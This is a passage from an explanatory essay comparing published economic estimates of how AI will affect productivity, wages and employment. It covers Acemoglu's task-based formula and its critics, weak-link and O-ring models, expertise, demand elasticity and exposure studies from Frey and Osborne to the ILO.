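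The 23% is based on costs when Svanberg and colleagues did their study, and Acemoglu applies it to a whole decade. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if system costs halved every year, automating half of vision work would be worthwhile by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be under half in 2042.

### Why language models may be different

Most of the cognitive work in the 20% involves language, and a firm that wants help with writing can pay for a language model that millions of other customers also use instead of building its own. *Russell's Teapot*, a 2026 essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, gives typical prices of $20 a month for ordinary users and $200 for programmers and other professionals. At a baker's wage of about $24 an hour, a $20 subscription pays for itself if it saves a worker ten hours a year. The essay argues that these prices are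 too low to last because they don't cover the cost of running the models. But even at ten times the price, the subscription would pay for itself by saving two hours a week.

Svanberg and colleagues note that language skills carry over from one setting to another much better than vision skills do, and that firms often have plenty of text to train on. But they still expect many uses to need expensive customising, for example to teach a model about a company's products. They leave open how much language work needs no customising.

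Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that vision is similar enough to language for the researchers' vision result to be informative about language. The researchers estimate that AI could technically do 80% of vision tasks, but that the cost of fitting it to each business brings this down to the 23%. This argument is reasonable for specialised work, such as answering questions about one manufacturer's spare parts, but weaker for drafting emails or summarising reports, where AI needs little fitting.

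Engineers' time is a large part of the cost of customising, and AI helps a great deal with programming, but Svanberg and colleagues' sensitivity tests suggest that the savings wouldn't change the result much. Cutting engineering costs by four-fifths raised the profitable share to no more than 33%. Making data and computing free and keeping only a small engineering team raised it to 49%. Assuming that one system could serve the whole economy raised it to 88%.

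*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is often the cheapest choice, because a good system may cost far less than a nearly perfect one. In the model, it pays to automate almost all of the visual work of airport security screeners, who mostly sort what they see into a few categories. For zoologists, who may have to tell 260 kinds of animal apart, it pays to automate less than half.

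Li and colleagues find that if every firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of pay for vision work, less than half the earlier figure. If all the firms in an industry group share one system, the figure rises to 96.7%. The result depends almost entirely on whether firms build their own systems or share them, and language models are mostly shared.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would spread quickly. Firms guard their data, and sellers have to win over customers one at a time. But the 23% figure is a cost estimate, so it is a poor measure of these obstacles.

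The two percentages also measure different things. A task counts as exposed if AI could speed it up, whereas the 23% is the share of vision work in which a system could replace the worker at a lower cost. A language model that saves a lawyer an hour on a contract doesn't have to meet that standard.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the research. They criticise the 23% for coming from vision and for assuming that AI gets no cheaper. With computing costs falling by 22% a year, Svanberg and colleagues' projections suggest to them that AI would be profitable in about half of exposed tasks within ten years. They put exposure at 60%, from a study that rated workers' abilities instead of their tasks. They also included the programming experiment, which raises the average labour saving to 40%. With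 labour at 57% of costs, the result is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8%

over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. By choosing the lowest and highest inputs they thought defensible, they got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

The 60% is the weakest of these inputs. It is a share of tasks, but the formula needs a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume the two are similar. They also made a separate estimate from history. Annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI does as much for productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 if it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

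The table shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs. The first and last two rows use published inputs. Each of the others changes one of Acemoglu's inputs and keeps the rest. "Labour saved" is the share of all paid work that AI would make unnecessary if output didn't grow.

| Inputs | Work affected | Labour saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's main estimate | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.66% |
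| Profitable share 10.8% (each firm builds its own system) | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Profitable share 50% (AI gets cheaper) | 10% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Profitable share 96.7% (firms share systems) | 19% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel's central estimate | 30% | 12% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel's highest inputs | 54% | 22% | 12.4% |

The highest gain is about forty times the lowest, and researchers have defended every input in the table.

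OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) reached estimates between Acemoglu's and those of Aghion and Bunel. In *Miracle or Myth?*, they replaced the 23% with likely adoption rates and modelled how industries buy from one another. They found that AI would add an estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, and 0.3 to 0.9 in a later version.

They also found an inconsistency in the third step. The 40% from the writing experiment is a saving in time, while the 14% from customer service is a gain in output, but Acemoglu averages them as if they were on the same scale. A worker who takes 40% less time on each task can do 67% more tasks in an hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67. Across seven experiments, *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* puts the average gain at 37% as reported and 57% when every result is converted to a gain in output. The mistake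 has little effect on Acemoglu's calculation. Putting his two experiments on the logarithmic scale that suits the formula raises their average from 27% to about 32%, and the ten-year productivity gain from 0.66% to 0.79%.

Anthropic applied the same framework to records of how people use its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares the two estimates. Anthropic sells Claude, and the people who already use it are probably those it helps most.

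### Old inputs and new agents

Acemoglu's inputs describe AI as it was between about 2020 and 2023. The customer service experiment ran in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the writing experiment ran in 2022. In both experiments, a person did the job with help from AI. Svanberg and colleagues priced computing at April 2023 rates.

AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, can do a whole task and leave a person to check the result. If checking takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, the labour saving is 80% instead of 27%. That change alone would triple Acemoglu's gain to about 2%. With shared systems as well, the gain would reach about 8%, and AI would save 15% of all labour. Agents could also do some tasks that the raters didn't count as exposed, which would raise the first input too.

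In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, published after the paper, Acemoglu said of the new tasks generative AI would create for people, "I don't think we know those yet." The article reports that his paper estimated a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, which equals four to six months of ordinary US growth at about 3% a year.

The INET essay defends Acemoglu's estimate as deliberately conservative and reasonable. Its claim that language models can't reason is out of date, but its economic evidence doesn't depend on that claim. It cites a survey in which economists expected AI to add only about 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth in 2030, which is low, though still about three times Acemoglu's figure. In another survey, of 5,000 office workers at large companies, 40% of non-managers said AI saved them no time. If that is typical, the 27% is too high for many workplaces,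 and newer technology won't automatically raise the actual figure.

The first input, the share of work AI can help with, limits the answer most. If that share is 20%, AI can't save more than 20% of labour, however cheap and capable it becomes. Khosla's claim needs a share of at least 64%. Aghion and Bunel's 60% almost reaches that, and they were describing the same kind of economy as Acemoglu at about the same time. Much of the gap between low and high estimates therefore comes from how researchers decided which tasks to count as exposed.

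## The case that the remaining tasks matter more than the share automated

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, more optimistic about AI and office work than he had been a year earlier, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job" and each worker gets far more done. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans applies this idea to a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. She can spend the time on strategy and on understanding her client, and if her service gets better and cheaper, more people may want it. But if the amount of legal work stays the same, her firm needs fewer lawyers.

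Both outcomes are possible when 90% of the job is automated, so economists who share Gans's view spend little effort on finding the right percentage. They look at which tasks are left, who can do them and how much more customers will buy. They also expect people to take on tasks that don't exist yet.

### Weak links

If robots cooked a restaurant's food and washed its dishes for free, but customers still insisted on waiters, the restaurant could serve only as many people as its waiters could look after. Economists call the waiters' task a bottleneck or a weak link, and the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that whole economies work this way. Computers are their main example. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million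 times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

Weak links can make the remaining workers much better off. Suppose AI does a share *m* of the tasks that people now do, at no cost, and the workers move into the other tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the real wage rises by a factor of

(1 − *m*)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. If *m* is 80%, the same workers cover a fifth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets five times as much labour. When σ is close to 0, production needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Output rises fivefold and so does the wage, since the free tasks earn nothing and all the income goes to workers. When σ is 0.5, plentiful AI work can make up for some of the scarce human work. That multiplies output by another five, and the wage rises 25-fold.

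| Share of people's tasks that AI does for nothing | Wage, σ near 0 | Wage, σ = 0.3 | Wage, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 100% | cost of the machine | cost of the machine | cost of the machine |

At 100% the formula breaks down, because workers have no tasks left to move into. Employers then won't pay a person more than the machine costs, which is nothing if the machine is free. So the same worker could be 400 times better off at 95% automation and have no income at 100%. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) found the same reversal for complex tasks made up of many steps. Automating some of the steps raises demand for people to do the others, but automating all of them lowers demand for people.

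The formula only works if σ is below 1. Above that, enough AI output could make up for any missing human work, and there would be no bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 because studies of how easily machines as a whole replace labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%, as we would expect if other tasks limit output. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some estimates are above 1.

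Small differences in σ greatly change how much GDP rises. Jones and Tonetti imagine AI supplying unlimited amounts of all the work that people now do at a computer, which they roughly estimate at a third of GDP. If the workers it replaces don't take up other tasks, GDP rises by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3, rises by half when σ is 0.5, and more than triples when σ is 0.75.

The formula also assumes that everybody earns the same wage and can move freely to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the business deal is office work. If the last fifth of tasks looks like this, an accountant would have to become an electrician or a carer to share in the 25-fold wage rise.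 Until enough accountants do, the gain goes to people who already have those jobs. Weak links are therefore a better argument that human labour in general will stay valuable than that cognitive labour will.

The 25-fold rise in wages also assumes that the economy has 25 times as many buildings, vehicles and other equipment, because the remaining workers use those too. Suppose instead that their quantity doesn't change, and that they initially earn a third of all income. With σ at 0.5 and 80% of people's tasks free, Jones and Tonetti's equations then give output 2.8 times as high but a wage 69% lower, because too many workers share too little equipment. In reality firms would build more, so the outcome would lie somewhere between these two cases, depending on how fast they built.

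AI isn't free either. With σ = 0.2, as in Korinek and Suh's example, the formula puts the wage at 7.5 times its starting level at 80% automation, close to their 6.6. At 90%, it gives 18 times, compared with their 1.6.

History is the better evidence that automating a high percentage of tasks needn't be a disaster. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks that each industry has done for decades and estimate how much of each one machines had taken over. In American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. By this measure, machines have already automated roughly as much of the work of 1950 as Khosla expects AI to automate of today's work. Workers still receive 58% of business income, down from 65%.

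Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and the 81% figure is ChatGPT's judgement of seventy years of industrial history. When they halve the speed of automation that ChatGPT reported, some of their main results shrink to almost nothing. The 81% also accumulated over 73 years, long enough for workers to retire from shrinking occupations instead of losing their jobs.

### Focus

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, the quality of every step multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad step can ruin the product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who has a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one of her tasks, she has more time for the others and does them better.

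Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the algebra. Suppose a lawyer has *n* equally important tasks and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. A machine takes over *k* of them and does each with quality θ (theta), where 1 is as well as she used to do it. Compared with before, her week's work is then worth

θ^*k* × (*n*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

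With five tasks and a 40-hour week, a machine that is exactly as good as she was gives these results:

| Tasks automated | Lawyer's hours on each remaining task | Value of the week's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.0 |
| 5 | none | 1.0 |

Automating three tasks makes the work over six times as valuable, but automating a fourth lowers its value. By then the lawyer spends 20 hours on each of her last two tasks and does them two and a half times as well as before, so a machine that only matches her old quality would do the fourth task worse than she now does. The machine would have to be 25% better than she used to be to justify automating the fourth task, and five times as good to justify automating the fifth. The first task is worth automating even if the machine does it less than half as well as she did.

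Because each task affects the value of the others, firms may automate several at once. Suppose a machine costs 1.7 times the value of the lawyer's original week for each task it does. Automating one task adds only 1.4 times that value, so the firm wouldn't do it, but automating two adds 3.6 times and costs 3.4. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adoption can come in jumps even while AI improves smoothly, that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement.

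Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones pointed out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, than in 2016. Reading scans is only part of their job, and he thinks automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wages. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does nearly everything they do.

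The numbers in the lawyer example depend on quality rising in proportion to time without limit, which is hard to believe because spending five times as long on a negotiation doesn't make it five times better. Once extra time stops helping, the lawyer can raise her output only by taking on more clients, and there may not be enough of them. In some office jobs, the tasks also don't depend on each other the way a space shuttle's parts do. If a clerk answers emails and files expenses, a machine that does the expenses frees time but doesn't make the emails any more valuable.

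The table also leaves out the lawyer's wage. The work is worth 5.0 when she keeps one task and 1.0 when all five are automated, so the firm would gain by automating all five if her wage were more than about 4.0.

### Expertise

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine calculation and record-keeping, and computers took over much of it. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their number rose by 175%. In their essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, David Autor and Neil Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the computers took.

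Accounting software took over the easy part of the accounting clerk's job, filing and basic arithmetic. It left problem-solving and difficult reconciliations, which fewer people can do, so the number of clerks fell and their pay rose. Scanners and inventory systems took over the hard part of the inventory clerk's job, the tracking and pricing calculations. They left mostly counting and stocking shelves, which many more people could do, so employment grew and pay fell.

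Slides for an economics course at MIT (2026) apply the idea to an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks. If the lost tasks are expert ones, employment rises and wages stay flat or fall, whereas if they are inexpert, wages rise and employment stays flat or falls. Labour productivity rises in both cases, so neither the 25% share nor the productivity gain is enough to predict which will happen.

The underlying paper, Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), measures how expert a task is by how specialised the vocabulary in its description is, and applies this measure to 303 American occupations. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. Autor and Thompson also found that losing tasks reduces both wages and employment when expertise stays the same. The number of tasks lost therefore still matters, and automation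 that removes both easy and hard tasks could leave a job with lower pay and fewer workers.

The evidence is less clear-cut than the example of accounting and inventory clerks suggests. Accounting clerks' average pay may have risen partly because the less skilled third left, which would raise the average even if nobody got a pay rise. If hours stayed the same, the occupation's total pay fell by about 5%. Inventory clerks also benefited from the growth of online shopping, which would have created warehouse jobs whether or not the work got easier. The comparison across 303 occupations is stronger evidence, but it covers decades in which computers mostly followed rules written by programmers.

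AI can take over expert tasks in many more occupations. Autor and Thompson expect it to do the simpler parts of a senior software engineer's job and the core of a junior's, so seniors may earn more and juniors less. Doctors may lose income as AI learns to diagnose and nurses use it to do work that law or custom now reserves for doctors. Something similar has already happened to taxi drivers. Krass points out in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* that London cabbies have to memorise the city's streets, but satellite navigation lets people who haven't done so drive passengers, and there are now far more Uber and Lyft drivers than taxi drivers.

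This is good for patients and passengers, but a worker whose income depends on a rare skill can lose much of her pay even as her occupation grows. A forecast that counts only jobs would not include that loss.

### Demand

Whether a more productive occupation grows or shrinks depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten and customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs one worker. If a lower price leads customers to want several hundred a day, the firm has to hire.

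The price elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for an accountant's report by 80%, the price also falls by 80%, and the elasticity is *e*. Employment is then 0.2^(1 − *e*) times its old level. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 2.2 times as many reports and employment falls by 55%. At 1, they buy five times as many and employment doesn't change. At 1.5, they buy eleven times as many and employment rises by 124%.

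Khosla has made two conflicting forecasts for medicine. The one in which spending on doctors stays the same implies an elasticity of exactly 1, and the other implies an elasticity below 1.

The employment figures make the case for more jobs look stronger than it is, because they assume wages are the firm's only cost. If half the cost of a report is office space, software and insurance, which AI doesn't make cheaper, cutting labour by 80% lowers the price by only 40%.

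| Price elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if labour is the whole cost | Change in jobs if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −55% | −74% |
| 1 | 0% | −67% |
| 1.5 | +124% | −57% |

If labour makes up half the cost, employment holds steady only if the price elasticity of demand is above 3, and few services are that sensitive to price. If the firm keeps some of the saving as profit, the price falls less, which is worse for employment. A better product could help, since a report that is more useful as well as cheaper may find more buyers.

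Bank tellers are the usual example of demand saving an occupation. Cash machines took over handing out money, so each branch needed fewer tellers and became cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers did not fall much for decades. If tellers per branch fall by a third, the number of branches has to rise by half to keep the total the same, and something like that happened.

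Cash machines had taken over one of a teller's tasks and made the others more useful, but online and mobile banking later gave customers less reason to visit the branches where tellers did all of them. Banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell. Anyone who had studied the occupation after thirty years of cash machines would have concluded, correctly for the time, that automation hadn't hurt it.

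Demand can also stop growing as prices fall. Most people need only one tax return a year, however cheap it gets. Customers may respond strongly to the first price cuts for an occupation's services but ignore later ones. They then spend the money they save on something else, which may create jobs, as Albrecht argues, but in other occupations.

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, raise a more general objection. The calculation above takes customers' incomes as given, but workers are customers too. If AI displaces them faster than they can find other jobs, they spend less, and every firm loses sales. A firm that automates keeps all of the savings on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales, so competing firms automate more than is good for them as a group, even if they all foresee this. In this model, only a tax on automation fixes the problem, because it makes each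 firm pay for the demand it destroys. Retraining and a universal basic income do not.

The danger to total demand is greatest if automation is fast. Demand doesn't have to fall if displaced workers soon find other jobs, or if the firms' owners spend their profits on things that people make. By Falk and Tsoukalas's argument, the five-year version of Khosla's claim is therefore more worrying than the 25-year version.

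### New tasks

The list of tasks has changed historically, though the discussion so far treats it as fixed. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupational specialities that hadn't existed in 1940. US statistical agencies didn't recognise web designers before 1990, social media managers before 2005 or data scientists before 2018.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), automation takes tasks from workers and reduces employment and labour's share of income, while new tasks do the reverse. What happens to workers depends on which process is faster. In later research on American data, they found that new tasks kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but ran at only about half its rate between 1987 and 2017. They inferred both rates from labour's share of income in each industry rather than by counting tasks, treating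 an otherwise unexplained fall as automation and an unexplained rise as new tasks. Anything else that changed the share could therefore distort the result.

Korinek and colleagues call the number of new human tasks per automated task the reinstatement ratio. Suppose AI automated 64% of all work, the minimum that Khosla's 2024 claim implies. If the ratio were about 1, as in the earlier period, people would end up with as many tasks as they started with, but at the later period's ratio of about a half, they would be short by 32% of all work.

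Keeping pace would also be harder than before. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American business each year. To reach 64% in 25 years, AI would have to take over 4.1% of the remaining tasks each year. That is about the rate they find for the computer industry, the fastest they measured, and AI would have to match it across the whole economy.

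New tasks often go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Few factory workers who lost their jobs to machines became programmers, and Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists whose skills AI surpasses will become AI researchers. A reinstatement ratio of 1 would keep the total amount of human work steady but do little for a 55-year-old who can't switch. Gans thinks some new work will come from firms redesigning jobs. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, its radiologists' prospects depend on whether it has them supervise the software and advise other doctors, or hires specialists to supervise it.

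Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also assumes that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks, which is doubtful if AI can learn those tasks too. Computers created jobs in web design, social media management and data analysis. People filled those jobs because computers couldn't do the work, but AI can now do much of the work in all three fields.

### When AI takes the bottleneck too

Jobs with few tasks are the most vulnerable. Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although standard exposure ratings put consultants at greater risk. A consultant has seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, while a long-haul driver mostly drives. If automating one task costs a firm $10 million, the firm has little reason to pay for it when the worker has 19 other tasks and still has to be paid. It has a strong reason when that task is the only one left, because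 automating it saves the whole salary.

This incentive also threatens jobs with many tasks. As AI gets better at them one by one, the consultant's job comes to resemble the driver's, and each step makes it more worthwhile to automate the rest. A reader commenting on Imas's essay infers that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable until firms could automate the last task, and that the jobs would then disappear abruptly. If so, rising pay in an occupation would be weak evidence that it is safe.

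Autor and Thompson use chess and Go to show how short the period can be in which people improve on what computers do alone. For a while, teams of a person and a computer beat both the best people and the best computers playing alone. Then the computers improved until the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson suspect customer service may be going the same way, even though AI tools currently help new staff learn faster.

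A machine may harm workers without taking over their last remaining task. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who find less meaning in their work once they know a machine could do it. If wages adjust fully, employers make up for the loss with higher pay. If wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of the loss. A company that sells such machines can profit from demonstrating them publicly, because the demonstration alone makes human work less attractive.

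None of this refutes the weak-links argument, because Jones and Tonetti don't claim that the links are permanent. In one of their simulations, people keep a few per cent of tasks forever, and the share of income that goes to machines falls to zero. In another, machines eventually do everything, and that share rises to 100%. If automation continues at its historical pace, GDP growth is practically identical in both cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth in the early decades which case they were in.

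Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with people who expect a faster transformation about how soon the last tasks will be automated. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, all machines improve as quickly as computers have. Economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in the version that Jones presented in May, and full automation arrives before 2060. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In Restrepo's model, described earlier, AI eventually takes part in every bottleneck, but the model gives no date.

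Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs that aren't fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050. They think human labour could one day lose its scarcity value altogether, leaving most people with nothing to sell. They also think democracies might be in trouble well before then if labour's share of income fell fast.

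## The published estimates and what each one counted

Most of the percentages quoted about AI and work come from about a dozen estimates. Some researchers counted the jobs that machines could do entirely. Others counted workers with at least a few tasks that AI could help with, added up tasks, hours or wages, or tried to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Headlines often omit what the researchers counted.

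### Whole jobs: 47% and 9%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They first labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers at an Oxford University workshop. An occupation got a 1 if they thought "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given plenty of data, and otherwise a 0. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

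To rate the rest, Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET scores for things that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others, and trained a model to predict the labels from those scores. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability that machines could do it. Occupations above 70% counted as high-risk and employed 47% of workers, about 65 million people. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

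Frey and Osborne estimated a 98% chance that machines could do the whole job of a bookkeeping clerk. People often misread such figures as the share of the job that machines could do. Frey and Osborne considered only what was technically possible and left out what it would cost, so the 47% figure isn't a forecast of job losses either. To test their model, they hid half of the 70 labels and checked whether it could reproduce them. It did well, which shows that the labels were consistent but doesn't show that they were right.

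Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, misquote the figure as 47% of occupations, when it is 47% of employment. The two shares can differ a lot, because one large occupation such as retail sales employs more people than dozens of small ones combined.

As a forecast of job losses, the 47% has been wrong so far. The US had about 143 million jobs in 2010, the year of Frey and Osborne's data, and 163.5 million people at work in 2025. Frey and Osborne expected the first wave of automation to replace most office and administrative support workers, but 30.6 million Americans still work in sales and office occupations. These figures don't refute a claim about what machines *could* do, and the two decades run until 2033.

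Their judgement of which work would be hard to automate has held up only in part. They wrote that even software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", which now looks far-sighted. But they thought highly creative occupations were safe for decades, because nobody could state our creative values clearly enough to program them. Language models avoided that problem by learning from examples, and now write stories and advertising copy.

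Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used the same 70% cut-off and put 9% of jobs above it, both in the US and on average across 21 countries. Their research institute, ZEW, gives the time frame as the next two decades in its summary, *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*.

Both studies count jobs, but Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeper in the country the same rating, while Arntz and colleagues rated workers individually. They used an OECD survey that asks people about their tasks at work. First they gave each American in the survey Frey and Osborne's ratings for her type of occupation. Then they estimated how those ratings varied with workers' tasks, education, pay and employer, and used the result to predict a new rating for each person. Workers who cooperate with colleagues or spend time influencing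 people got lower ratings.

Group work and face-to-face contact are common even in occupations that Frey and Osborne thought almost certain to be automatable. Only 24% of bookkeeping clerks do their jobs with neither. Among retail salespeople, whose jobs Frey and Osborne gave a 92% chance of being automatable, the share is 4%.

The figure fell so far because of the cut-off. Suppose 100 bookkeepers all have a rating of 98%, so all 100 are at high risk. If the 24 who work alone keep that rating and the other 76 drop to 65% (an invented figure), the average rating falls only to 73%, but the number at high risk falls to 24. Arntz and colleagues did find that most ratings moved towards the middle, with few workers left at either extreme.

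The 9% estimate deserves as much suspicion as the 47% estimate. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's ratings, so they didn't independently judge what machines can do. Predictions from a statistical model also tend to vary less than the data behind them, which alone would push some ratings below 70%. Even if software can't replace the hour a day a bookkeeper spends meeting clients, it could still take over the other seven hours.

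The two methods also gave very different estimates for Germany. One study using Frey and Osborne's ratings put 59% of jobs at risk. Arntz and colleagues estimated 12%, and warn that even this lower figure is not a forecast of job losses.

### Workers with some exposed tasks

When large language models arrived, researchers started to rate individual tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells such models. The raters were GPT-4, the authors, and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI.

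"GPTs are GPTs" counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It found that about 15% of all tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% when it included tasks that would first need further software built on the model. Most of its results count each of these tool-dependent tasks as half a task. On that basis, about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

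Two errors can turn this estimate into something like Khosla's claim. Leaving out "at least 10% of their tasks" gives "80% of jobs are exposed to AI". Taking "exposed" to mean "replaceable" then gives "AI could replace 80% of jobs". The resemblance to Khosla's number is a coincidence, since the 80% here is the share of workers who meet the low threshold of having 10% of their tasks exposed.

If all her tasks take equally long, a worker who just meets the 10% threshold spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the tasks that count, and halving the time for those tasks saves her two hours. If Khosla is right about her job, AI could do 32 of her 40 hours.

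The two percentages also imply that at least 15.6% of all tasks are exposed, which is the share if 19 workers in 100 have exactly half their tasks exposed, 61 have exactly a tenth and 20 have none. The real share is higher, because most workers are well above the minimum. In the average occupation, the human raters estimated that 30% of tasks were exposed, and GPT-4 estimated 34%. Khosla's 2024 claim implies at least 64%. He means work that AI can do, while Eloundou and colleagues included work that a person still does with AI's help, and they gave no date for when any of it would happen.

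Acemoglu started from these ratings to reach his 4.6% estimate, and other researchers have since re-rated the tasks for newer models. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their raters knew language models well but mostly hadn't worked in the occupations, and that the ratings suggested barbers were quite exposed.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also estimated how many jobs have some exposure to AI. In January 2024 it put the share at almost 40% worldwide and about 60% in rich countries. In rich countries, it judged that AI was likelier to help workers in roughly half of the exposed jobs and likelier to do their main tasks in the other half. The 60% figure is therefore about twice the share of jobs the IMF considered under threat.

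A year later, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, published a lower figure. Its May 2025 press release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, classes a quarter of the world's jobs as exposed. The ILO expects most of these jobs to change rather than disappear. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) puts only 3.3% of workers in the most exposed category.

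The ILO's method addresses the raters' main weakness by asking people who do the work. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the ILO's researchers started from a Polish list of 29,753 tasks and had 1,640 workers judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on the results rated the remaining tasks. The drawback is that the method uses the tasks of clerks in Poland to represent those of clerks everywhere.

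The share of jobs exposed to generative AI is 11% in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. People in poor countries mostly do other kinds of work. Murugan and colleagues report that 73% of workers in Mozambique are in agriculture and 5% do office or knowledge work, compared with 0.4% and 61% in the US.

The ILO's 34% for rich countries is still far below the 80% for the US, and much of the difference comes from where the researchers set the threshold. The chart in Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* has four grades of exposure and a separate category for "minimal" exposure. Eloundou and colleagues' 10% threshold probably includes many jobs that the ILO would call minimal.

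A count of jobs above a threshold can look alarming even when the scores are modest. Gupta and Kumar predict that 93.2% of the 236 occupations they studied will face at least a "moderate" risk of displacement in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. On their scale, moderate risk starts at 0.35 and high risk at 0.65. The occupations they identify as most at risk, such as credit analysts and judges, score only 0.43 to 0.47.

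### Shares of work: tasks, hours and wages

Khosla's 64% is a share of work, so the comparable estimates are those that add up work instead of counting people. The best known is in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. They estimated that generative AI could automate a quarter of current work in the US and Europe if it "delivers on its promised capabilities".

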